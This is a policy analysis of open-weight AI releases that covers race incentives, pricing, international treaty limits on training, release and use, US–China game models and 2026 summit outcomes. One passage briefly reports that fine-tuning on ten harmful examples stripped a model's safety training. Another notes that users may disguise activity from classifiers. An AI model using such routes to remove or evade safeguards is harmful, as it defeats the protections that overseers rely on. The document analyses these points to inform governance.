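The finding is weak. The researchers looked for it after the data failed to support their planned hypotheses, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The experiment also studied players in a game rather than people running AI companies. A documented case of a laboratory cutting its safety work because an open-weight model was catching up would be better evidence, but neither this experiment nor the race models provide one.

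### If every laboratory published everything

Complete openness might make the race safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, laboratories go too fast because arriving earlier makes them more likely to win the market, and because each considers only its own share of the risk that its speed adds.

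If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead by moving faster. Each laboratory's research would bring the rewards and the danger closer for everyone in the same proportion, so each would choose the pace that suits the group. In Gan's main example, three racing laboratories take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. At the group's preferred pace, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. The 75% comes from a scenario and is not an estimate. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the slower pace reduces it to about 4%.

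Real releases are far from this ideal because developers publish late and keep much of their research private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals. Releasing weights shares a finished model but not necessarily the findings behind it, so it could add competitors without removing the reward for being first. In the same example, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. Free weights would therefore make the race more dangerous if they helped a fourth developer reach the frontier, whereas publication by all of the leaders would make it safer.

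### What cheap models do to the race

Open models also affect the race by taking income from closed developers. *how do open ai models affect incentive to race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that customers will pay for a closed model only the value it adds over the best free one. Suppose a company's current model is worth 10 a day to each customer and an upgrade would be worth 14.

| Value of the best free model | Price of the current model | Price of the upgrade | Extra income from upgrading |
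|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 12 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When the free model improves from 6 to 9, the company loses three-quarters of its income but gains as much from upgrading as before. Its incentive to upgrade weakens only when the free model overtakes its current one. But even in the middle row, a company that pays for research out of its income would have less to spend. Cheap open models could therefore slow the race. Bostrom likewise thought that research spending might fall if openness removed the profits of exclusivity.

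Replies to the post give reasons to doubt this. Founders tend to be confident of success, so poor prospects may take a long time to discourage them. Governments care less about profit, and a government that had stopped trying to catch up might invest heavily once an open model brought its researchers close to the frontier. Developers may also race one another to have the best open model.

Prices fell in 2026. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, by 80% on July 30, five weeks after announcing it. Woolf (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that, at the old price, Luna would have compared poorly with DeepSeek's V4-Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. In *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, Liu (2026) attributes both decisions to Chinese competition.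 Competition between the two American companies and cheaper computing may also have contributed. Patience argues that open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge even without winning much of the market.

The leading models have kept more of their pricing power. ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) reports that about 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable and 87 cents from V4-Pro, and that companies now save the expensive models for the hardest parts of a job. The software company Cursor put the cost of building a web browser at just over $10,000 with only OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and at $1,339 with its own model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 together. If closed developers can charge high prices only for work that cheaper models can't do, they have more reason to stay ahead. Cheap models could then speed up the race, at least among companies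 that can still raise money.

Investment does not appear to have stopped, and Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast in October, though more slowly than before, according to Patience. A company under pressure might cut safety work first, because much of its benefit goes to people who aren't customers. But Woolf, Liu and ChinaTechNews cover prices and costs, not safety budgets, so it remains unknown whether cheap models have led companies to cut safety work.

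### The danger of a long lead

The best argument for accepting a closer race is that an ambitious leader might use a nine-month lead to seize power with an AI that nobody else has, instead of using it to fix a safety problem. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A group with far better AI than anyone else might need few of them, and if it seized power, it might be impossible to remove. Allowing one group such a lead could therefore be as permanent a mistake as publishing dangerous weights.

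Closed access gives outsiders little protection against abuse by the provider. Commey lists surveillance, discriminatory refusals, sudden withdrawal and political capture among the risks when a provider controls access. A company could promise not to abuse its position, but a later owner or government could break the promise. Nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have already stored. This argument for open release can hold even if the public is no wiser than the developers, as long as many groups with similar AI can check one another and this is safer than trusting one group with no equal.

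Bostrom accepted that openness makes it less likely that a small group will control the future, which was one of the reasons OpenAI gave for its founding. But he pointed out that if some future weapon is cheap to make and very hard to defend against, having more powerful, independent groups raises the chance that one of them will use it. Having many AI systems might not keep each of them in check either, since systems built from the same open model could share the same flaw.

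Releasing weights also spreads too little power to support the argument. It gives people a finished model but not the chips to train a better one, and Bostrom expected computing power to matter more once everyone had the same algorithms. A developer that gained a decisive lead could stop releasing its weights. Open weights therefore protect people best when the open models are close to the frontier, but that is also when they shorten the leader's head start most.

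Bostrom suggested other ways to make losing the race less damaging, including joint research ventures and developers owning shares in one another. These would reduce the reward for rushing without giving the technology to everyone. But they would mostly protect the developers and their investors, and people outside the arrangement would still have to trust whoever won.

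## What can an international agreement still control once weights are public?

States that wanted to contain a dangerous capability could agree to restrict the training, release or use of models. The US and China have agreed on little of this so far. In July 2026 they and the other APEC economies endorsed open-source models with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that at a September summit the two countries planned a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November.

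Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) went much further, drafting a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and think that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. Under their draft, the US and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

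### Limits on training

A training limit usually caps the number of computing operations a developer may use. This is a crude measure of a model's ability, but inspectors can check it because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which draw a lot of power and come from very few factories.

The draft treaty sets three thresholds. The table shows how long it would take to reach each one with 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster anyone could keep without monitoring.

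| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²² operations | Needs approval and monitoring | 7 days |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned | 73 days |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned | 2 years |

Open weights weaken the cap because they let anyone start from a model that has already been trained. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, four times what the draft would allow for a new model. Anyone who downloads R1 can train it further without repeating that computation. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the weights of many were public. Scher and colleagues accept this, so the draft lets people keep using these models and tries to prevent only large modifications. Such an agreement can slow further progress, but it can't reduce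 the capabilities that are already public, and every open release before it takes effect adds to them.

Even large modifications would be hard to prevent. A secret group with 16 H100s could reach the limit in ten weeks, and satellite images would show nothing unusual. The same amount of computing also achieves more as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in about two years 10²³ operations would achieve as much as 10²⁴ do now.

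The draft therefore also bans research that makes training more efficient, but this ban is harder to verify than the cap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide.

Some dangerous changes to a model take almost no computing power. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. A compute threshold low enough to cover such fine-tuning would also cover a great many harmless projects. A cap on training can delay more capable models, but it can't stop people from removing the safeguards on models that are already public.

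### Limits on release

A ban on publishing certain weights is much easier to check. A developer that wants people to use its model has to tell them where to download it, so other states would notice a violation without sending inspectors. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), also from MIRI, gives limits on open release its highest rating for technological readiness, meaning that they face no technical obstacle. The paper compares five plans for halting or restricting AI and concludes that such limits are essential to most of them.

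The parties would first have to decide which models to cover. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to release any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, and recommends independent testing of models that might have this capability. But testers can't yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, as Scher points out, so passing a test would not prove that a model was safe. The parties would also need a rule for what happens when a model fails. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that British and American government bodies have recognised limits on open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear way to impose them.

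If a party published a banned model, the others would know at once but could not undo the release. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can confirm that a country has destroyed a factory, but nobody could confirm that every copy of a model's weights had been deleted. Punishment could still discourage later releases, but it could prevent the first only if developers and their governments expected it in advance. However, if a laboratory secretly gave its weights to an allied government, other states might never find out.

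A government could also break the rule and deny it, by releasing a laboratory's weights on an anonymous file-sharing site and blaming hackers. The denial would be plausible, because Scher doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced state. The files would be identical whether the government released them, hackers did, or a rival state stole and published them to make the government look guilty.

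Investigators would need evidence from inside the laboratory. Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research. Several could help here, including company records, staff interviews, and rewards and asylum for whistleblowers. The agreement could also hold each state responsible for any leak from its laboratories, whoever caused it. A state would then gain nothing by falsely claiming theft, but a genuine victim would have a reason to hide the theft when other countries most needed a warning. A lighter penalty for prompt reporting might help, and the planned US–China incident channel would be an obvious place to report.

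The draft treaty relies on stopping developers from training dangerous models, and none of its fifteen articles bans the release of weights as such. Controlling training may be enough for new models, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training run above 10²² operations. Either side could presumably refuse unless the developer agreed to keep the weights private.

Existing closed models are a bigger gap. When the treaty took effect, several companies would hold private models trained with far more computing than the cap allows, and no article clearly forbids publishing them. Other parties might argue that publication would violate Article I, which prohibits advancing the world towards superintelligence, but an explicit ban would be safer. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues recommend that the US work with China on standards for open weights and for testing chemical,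 biological and nuclear risks. They list this as preparation for a treaty, so it would not bind anyone.

### Why one release is enough

An agreement on release has to restrain every developer that could publish a dangerous model, because one public copy is enough for everyone. If *N* developers each have an independent probability *p* of releasing it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

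With ten developers and a probability of 5% each, the probability that at least one does so is about 40%. To reduce that to 5%, each developer's probability would have to fall to about 0.5%.

| Developers able to release | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 15.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 16% |
| 4 | 4% | 19% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 82% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 97% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen even when everyone has good intentions. In their model, each member of a group can take some action alone and wants to do so only if it would benefit everyone. Each member estimates the benefit with some error, so a harmful action goes ahead if even one member mistakenly judges it beneficial. The last column of the table uses one of their examples, in which the true harm is as large as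 the typical error (one standard deviation). Each member then has a 15.9% chance of making this mistake, and in a group of four, at least one member does so about half the time.

One of their historical examples also concerns publication. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, thought this secrecy prevented public scrutiny of nuclear policy, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

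Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become more reluctant to act as the number of others who could act grows. In one of their calculations, a member of a group of four should go ahead only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. Likewise, a laboratory that thinks a release is safe should treat the restraint of nine capable rivals as evidence that it may be wrong.

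Real developers also have commercial reasons to publish, which the curse leaves out and which make a release more likely. But their decisions are not independent. If all ten relied on the same safety tests, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance of at least one release would be closer to 5% than to 40%.

A partial agreement could still do a lot of good. Suppose an agreement covers eight of the ten developers and cuts each one's probability from 5% to 0.5%. The combined probability for all ten falls from 40% to about 13%. Stricter rules for those eight would then achieve little, because the other two alone have a combined probability of nearly 10%.

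The same problem can occur in reverse when one member of a group can block something useful. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of treaties that every signatory must ratify. The MIRI draft has a similar weakness, because inspecting a suspected site requires the consent of both the US and China. If other countries suspected one of them of staging a leak, that country could veto an inspection of its own laboratory. The draft partly compensates by having the US and China each run their own verification effort, drawing on their intelligence services.

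### Limits on use

An agreement could forbid certain uses of AI, such as designing pathogens. While a model is available only through its provider, governments can require the provider to enforce the ban. Once the weights are public, enforcement depends on the companies that rent out computing power or host models, and on the chips themselves.

Scher considers two measures that inspectors could impose on monitored chips. One is to run classifiers on everything a model reads and writes, though users may be able to disguise what they are doing. The other is to let the chips run only approved models. The closest precedent is digital rights management, the technology meant to stop people from copying films and music, which Scher says has a poor record. Both measures work only on monitored chips. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so inspectors would have to monitor nearly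 all chips to be confident.

Under the draft treaty, some of today's large open-weight models could run on unmonitored clusters. The limit for these clusters is 16 H100s or the same computing power in other chips. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but computes at the same speed, so GLM-5.2, which needs eight H200s, would use half of the limit. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which needs at least 16 H200s, could run exactly at the limit. Kimi K3 would exceed it on the eight B300s that vLLM suggests, since each is more than twice as fast as an H100.

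Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an old one for dangerous work. They were less worried about this in August 2025, when existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Their assessment did not cover the risk of cyberattacks, and public models have become much more capable in that area since then.

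Lowering the limit would mean searching for ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find, so even the limit of 16 would be hard to enforce. Barnett and colleagues hope personal computers can stay exempt, but doubt this will be possible if sufficiently advanced models have already spread. People who dislike surveillance therefore have some reason to accept limits on release, because governments have less reason to monitor everyone else's computers if the most dangerous models stay private.

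Gomes would rely partly on legal liability. Cloud companies would be liable for hosting models on chips without built-in checks, and businesses for harm caused by models they had modified. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but Gomes accepts that it does little about people who misuse a model privately. Built-in checks would reach more of those people, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. Manufacturers would then have to replace or refit existing chips.

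### Leaving an agreement

The draft treaty has no end date. A state may leave with 12 months' notice, during which it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes looser terms for an agreement that caps training. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not then agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any state could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

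Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took roughly that long. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. This reasoning does not apply to a limit on release. A state that leaves an agreement on training still needs time to train a better model, but a state with a finished model could publish it the same day it left an agreement on release. It could later rejoin, as the US did with the Paris climate agreement, but it could not withdraw the published weights.

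A fixed end date creates another difficulty. Finke warns that developers who expect a cap on training to lapse could spend the final months preparing to expand. Under a limit on release, they could stockpile finished models and publish them all when the limit expired. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing that the limit would still apply to any model trained while the agreement was in force, although a state willing to break its promises could ignore this rule.

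### The encryption precedent

Governments have tried before to control files that anyone can copy. Until 1996 the United States classed encryption software as a military item and required a licence to export it. Such software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. US customs investigated him for three years before prosecutors dropped the case. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a later printed version and rebuilt the program from it.

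The controls had more effect on companies. Netscape gave foreign customers a browser with weaker encryption than its American version, and in 1995 a French student broke a message protected by it in eight days. The US government relaxed most of the rules in 2000. By then the controls had kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years but had done little to stop people determined to get it. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys made for export.

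A limit on releasing weights would probably also restrain companies such as Moonshot and Meta, which have offices, customers and revenue to lose, more than someone who shares a copy anonymously.

Weights should nevertheless be easier to control than encryption was. A good programmer could write an encryption program on a home computer using published mathematics, so foreign companies made their own. Very few organisations can train a frontier model, and an agreement that included the US and China would cover most of them. The encryption program PGP also ran on ordinary computers, while Kimi K3 for now needs a powerful server. PGP's source code was published as a book, but this would not work for K3's weights because the files would fill about a billion pages.

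Weights may also have a weaker claim to legal protection than encryption source code. In 1999 a US appeals panel held that such code was protected speech, partly because programmers use it to exchange ideas, though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. That argument is harder to make for weights because people can't read them.

But failing to control model weights could do much more harm than failing to control encryption did. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, and its spread made online banking and shopping safer. Police and intelligence agencies lost some access to communications, but no single copy of PGP could cause a catastrophe. Controls that fail to stop a few determined people may still be worth having against cyberattacks, but they would be far less reassuring for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

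According to Scher, the closest precedent for controlling a type of software across many countries came in 2013, when members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their control list. About 40 states, not including China, use the arrangement to coordinate their export controls. However, its general rules exempt software that anyone may freely copy and pass on, so a developer can escape the controls by publishing. An agreement on open weights would instead have to treat publication as the most serious kind of export.

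## Would those who gain from release accept limits on it?

An agreement to limit releases would need the support of states whose companies benefit from open weights, and that support would depend partly on how much the limit would hurt those companies. Alibaba alone has released more than 470 Qwen models, according to *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (贾, 2026). A limit on only the most dangerous capabilities would affect almost none of these models, but it might cover the company's next flagship.

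### What a narrow limit would cost

The table gives a rough judgement for each motive, since nobody has measured these costs.

| Motive for release | Cost of a limit on only the most dangerous capabilities | What could replace the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Selling complements | Low, because other free models still create demand for chips and cloud services | Running the withheld model for customers under a private licence |
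| Weakening rivals | High, because only a near-frontier model threatens the best paid ones | Cheap hosted access, which also pushes prices down |
| Setting standards | Low, because small models account for most downloads | Smaller models and free tools |
| Recruiting talent | Low for well-known firms, higher for newcomers | Papers, and published results from independent testers |
| Soft power | Moderate, because the offer to other countries loses some prestige | Training, local-language models and subsidised hosting |
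| Blunting chip controls | High, because foreign companies could no longer freely host the best models | Private licences for approved hosts, or access to more chips |
| Independence | High for cyber defence, low for most other uses | Private copies for governments |

Soft power depends less on the best models than the summit speeches suggest. China News Service's *乌镇峰会观察* (2026) reports that Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, cited a Ugandan non-profit that used Qwen to build a model covering 68 African languages. A project like this needs a cheap model it can adapt, and gains little from a model's ability to break into networks.

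A limit on release would most hurt developers that are trying to catch up, because they rely on their best model to attract customers and foreign hosts. Under a limit, Moonshot could still license its weights privately to foreign hosts that screen their users, much as it already signs agreements with large hosts of Kimi K3. But each host would be another place from which someone could steal the weights.

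US chip policy makes these developers harder to persuade. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Chinese developers that lose this access will rely more on foreign hosts to run their models, so a limit on release would hurt them more.

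How much a developer would lose by accepting a limit also depends on which capability it covers. Few customers need help designing a pathogen, so a developer could probably remove the relevant material from its training data without losing much business. Finding flaws in software is much closer to ordinary programming, which many customers pay for. K3.1 Pro remained good at cyberattacks even though Moonshot said it had reduced that ability. If developers can't separate cyberattack ability from programming skill, a limit on it would force them to withhold their best product.

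Some developers also have a motive for release that no payment could replace. At a conference in Wuzhen on November 3, Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, said the company releases its models to bring about artificial general intelligence sooner. In his view, a company that blocks its competitors may keep its lead for a while but delays the benefits for everyone else. But he accepted that openness can make safety problems worse. DeepSeek is exploring ways to restrict some capabilities of its open models, according to Guangming Online's *人工智能乌镇对话* (2026).

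Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's work on Qwen language models, conceded on the same panel that open models carry extra safety risks. But he opposed a system that would restrict the strongest models and leave the weakest alone. He argued that people may be underestimating today's models, because better training methods could get more out of them in a few years. He preferred laws and industry standards that work outside the model. His argument is a good reason to doubt that tests can sort models reliably, but it also supports a wider safety margin before release.

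### A game between two states

Even if a state would lose little by accepting a limit, it might refuse for fear that a rival would release anyway. In an invented example, two states can each release a model with the same dangerous capability. If both withhold, each gets 0. If only one releases, it gains 3 in sales and influence, the other loses 2, and both suffer harm *d* from misuse. If both release, each gets 1 − *d*. The harm is the same whether one or both release, because one public copy is enough to cause it.

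| Harm (*d*) | Both withhold | Only one releases | Both release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 each | −2 for the releaser, −7 for the other | −4 each |
| 2 | 0 each | 1 for the releaser, −4 for the other | −1 each |
| 0.5 | 0 each | 2.5 for the releaser, −2.5 for the other | 0.5 each |

When *d* is 5, neither state gains by breaking mutual restraint. But a state that expects the other to release does better by releasing too, because its payoff is −4 rather than −7. The two states have the same interests here, but each needs enough confidence that the other will withhold, which makes this an assurance problem.

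The necessary confidence is easy to calculate. Releasing is always worth 3 more to a state than withholding, before counting harm. It causes extra harm only if the other state would have withheld, which has probability *q*. Withholding is therefore better when

*q* × *d* > 3

Each state has to be more than 60% confident in the other if *d* is 5, but only more than 30% confident if *d* is 10. Rivals that trust each other very little might therefore agree to limits on releasing the most dangerous capabilities.

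When *d* is 2, each state gains by releasing, whatever the other does. Both therefore release and end up with −1 each, when they would have had 0 if both had withheld. Assurance doesn't help, because a state that is certain the other will withhold still gains 1 by releasing. An agreement would need a penalty greater than 1, such as lost trade. When *d* is less than 1, both states do better if both release than if both withhold, so they have no reason to limit release.

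Two governments with identical interests could still disagree because they estimate *d* differently, but evidence could narrow that disagreement. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face breach. It quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who thinks the US could influence China by honestly showing what it has observed, and who considers the breach the most vivid evidence so far. If China concluded that the harm was closer to 5 than to 2, it would have reason to withhold even without a penalty.

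Governments that doubt their rivals will hold back may reject limits even when the harm is high. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in AI development, saying "the Chinese won't pause". He was talking about development in general, but the same expectation would lead a government to reject a limit on release.

### When one side leads

The states in the game so far are equals, but in practice the US leads with closed models and China follows with open ones. Suppose *d* is 5, publishing would cost the leader 1 in lost sales, and the follower would gain 6 from releasing because it is short of chips and foreign customers. The leader withholds in any case, and the follower releases, leaving the follower with 1 and the leader with −7.

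A mutual promise to withhold would not change the follower's mind, because the leader would be giving up nothing. But the two could still make a deal in which the leader gives the follower something worth 3 to each of them in return for withholding. The follower would then get 3 and the leader −3, and both would be better off than before.

Chips are the most obvious thing the US could offer China, but they may be less valuable to China than they seem. Bessent said in November that China could buy Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip the US would license for sale there, but had ordered few while developing its own chips. Chips would also be a poor way to enforce a deal, because China could allow a release after taking delivery and the US could not recover them.

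The US could instead offer China access to closed models for cyber defence. This has the advantage that the provider could end access if China broke the deal, but China would worry about depending on something Washington could switch off. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, report that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. No Chinese institution belongs to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave about 150 organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences. The analyst Paul Triolo called Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive" in the US.

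A third possibility is for the US to limit what its own laboratories do with closed models. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing probably worries more about an American laboratory losing control of a model than about Chinese companies losing control of theirs. If so, enforceable American safety rules would be worth something to China. They would also protect Americans, so the US might give up little overall by adopting them.

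In early September, a post from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV set out two principles for talks, which many observers interpreted as Beijing's conditions. The first was to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from technological competition. The second was that the US prove its rules bind American companies before asking China to restrict releases. The Center for American Progress thinks the US has largely met the second condition, since it temporarily restricted Mythos and Fable and got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. But Washington would be asking Beijing to restrict open releases, which the American review framework appears to exempt.

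### The case for starting with open weights

Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open weights are an unusually promising subject for US–China cooperation. Researchers anywhere can inspect and test a published model, so neither country has to trust the other's account of what the model can do. With a closed model, outsiders depend on whatever access the developer allows.

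Loke and Casper also think the two countries have similar interests. Both governments have endorsed open models and want to avoid a "Chernobyl Moment", an incident serious enough to turn the public against them. Released models cross borders whatever either government does. Chinese companies made 41% of the models people download from Hugging Face, even though China blocks the site. Finally, competition in AI now includes putting models to use throughout the economy, where one country's gain need not be the other's loss.

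The Chinese and US governments have both already started evaluating AI models. In 2025, according to Loke and Casper, China's internet regulator urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has tested DeepSeek's models. Loke and Casper propose a joint working group of technical and policy experts as a first step. The group could later develop shared standards for high-risk open models, and then "red lines", capabilities that neither open nor closed models should have.

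The argument that open weights allow outside inspection is strongest after publication, when it is too late to stop the release. Until then, outsiders know no more about an open-weight model than about a closed one. Moonshot sold hosted access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before it published the weights, and British and American testers assessed the model during that time. An agreement could make such a period compulsory and let testers from both countries use it. It would also need to specify who could stop the release if the results were alarming, which would be much harder to agree on than a testing method.

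The claim of shared interests is weaker. Both governments support open weights, but most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a limit would mostly affect China. Loke and Casper acknowledge that either country might be tempted to use safety standards against the other. Red lines that also covered closed models would affect the two countries more evenly and come closer to meeting CCTV's second condition.

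### The sceptics' case

MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the United States and China should talk about open models. They describe keeping such models secure and aligned as an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from joint work. But they think it would be a mistake to press China to restrict releases, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its AI industry on the pretext of safety. Such pressure would also contradict American policy, which encourages open models. They reject any deal that would give China more powerful chips in exchange for limits on its releases.

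One proposal is for each country to share its methods and then do what it thinks best, without making its actions conditional on the other's. Its example is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments already thought this was wise, so they only had to negotiate when and how to say so.

Independent action of this kind is enough when a state would withhold regardless of what the other did. It doesn't solve the assurance problem, where each state wants to withhold only if it expects the other to do the same. It also doesn't change the incentives when *d* is 2. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that talks might cover release restrictions once the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. Their approach could help governments reach that point, but several more generations of open models could appear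 in the meantime.

Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. Triolo suggests the governments could define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both aims too ambitious for the next phase.

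Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a practical obstacle to limits on release. In both the US and Chinese governments, few people have both the expertise to test advanced models and the authority to make decisions about them. CAISI has the deepest testing expertise in the US government but cannot block a release. China has several capable organisations, but none has clear responsibility for assessing frontier models. Even if the two countries' leaders agreed on a limit, there might be nobody able to turn it into a working rule.

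Asia Society thinks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest starting point for technical exchange, because neither government wants these capabilities to spread to third parties. Cyberattacks are more sensitive, since each country also uses them against the other. This fits the game, in which limits on the most harmful capabilities require the least trust. It also fits the commercial evidence, because removing knowledge of weapons would probably cost developers less than removing programming skill.

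### What the 2026 summits agreed

In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent said the dialogue would produce best practices to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Limiting the release of weights would be one way to do that, but so would better protection against theft. According to Loke and Casper, US media had listed misuse of open-source tools among three AI topics for the summit, though neither government confirmed this.

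China and the US held the first session of their AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. This setting could make it easier to exchange safety commitments for commercial concessions, the kind of bargain that MacCarthy and Schonander oppose.

At the Washington summit later that month, the governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Neither government mentioned open weights in the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House promised the next session "by November 2026", and China promised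 it "in November 2026".

Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could lead to common tests for open models, but it would not oblige anyone to withhold a model that failed.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he would not let strong regulations suppress AI. Bessent said the two sides had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the official Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.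 relations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Neither government's account includes a limit on open weights. The day after the meeting, Bessent described Chinese models as "dangerous" and called America's technological lead the best defence against them.

It is unclear whether the session due in November took place. The leaders may have counted their conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. But five days after the meeting, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still described the next session as scheduled for November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

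Abiri points out that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments' next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. This matters especially for open weights, which nobody can recall after an incident.

Analysts interviewed in September for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) expected modest steps at most. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but they also value AI as a way to compete globally, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

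### The nuclear suppliers

Rival states have shared a dangerous technology to gain influence before, and later agreed to limit it. In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed what became Atoms for Peace, a programme that gave other countries research reactors, fuel and training. The US wanted to win friends during the Cold War and create customers for American reactor makers. The Soviet Union and other suppliers offered similar help.

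In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive. It had made the plutonium in a reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the US, and had promised to use both peacefully. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the US, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's guidelines, published in 1978, required international inspections as a condition of many sales. They also called for restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, because both processes can provide material for bombs.

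The suppliers restricted the most dangerous part of the trade but kept selling reactors, and so kept most of their business and influence. A narrow limit on weights would similarly leave most open models unrestricted. Common rules also reduced each supplier's fear that a competitor would take the sales it gave up. In 1978 France withdrew from a deal to build a plutonium plant in Pakistan, although West Germany went ahead with a large nuclear deal with Brazil that included enrichment technology.

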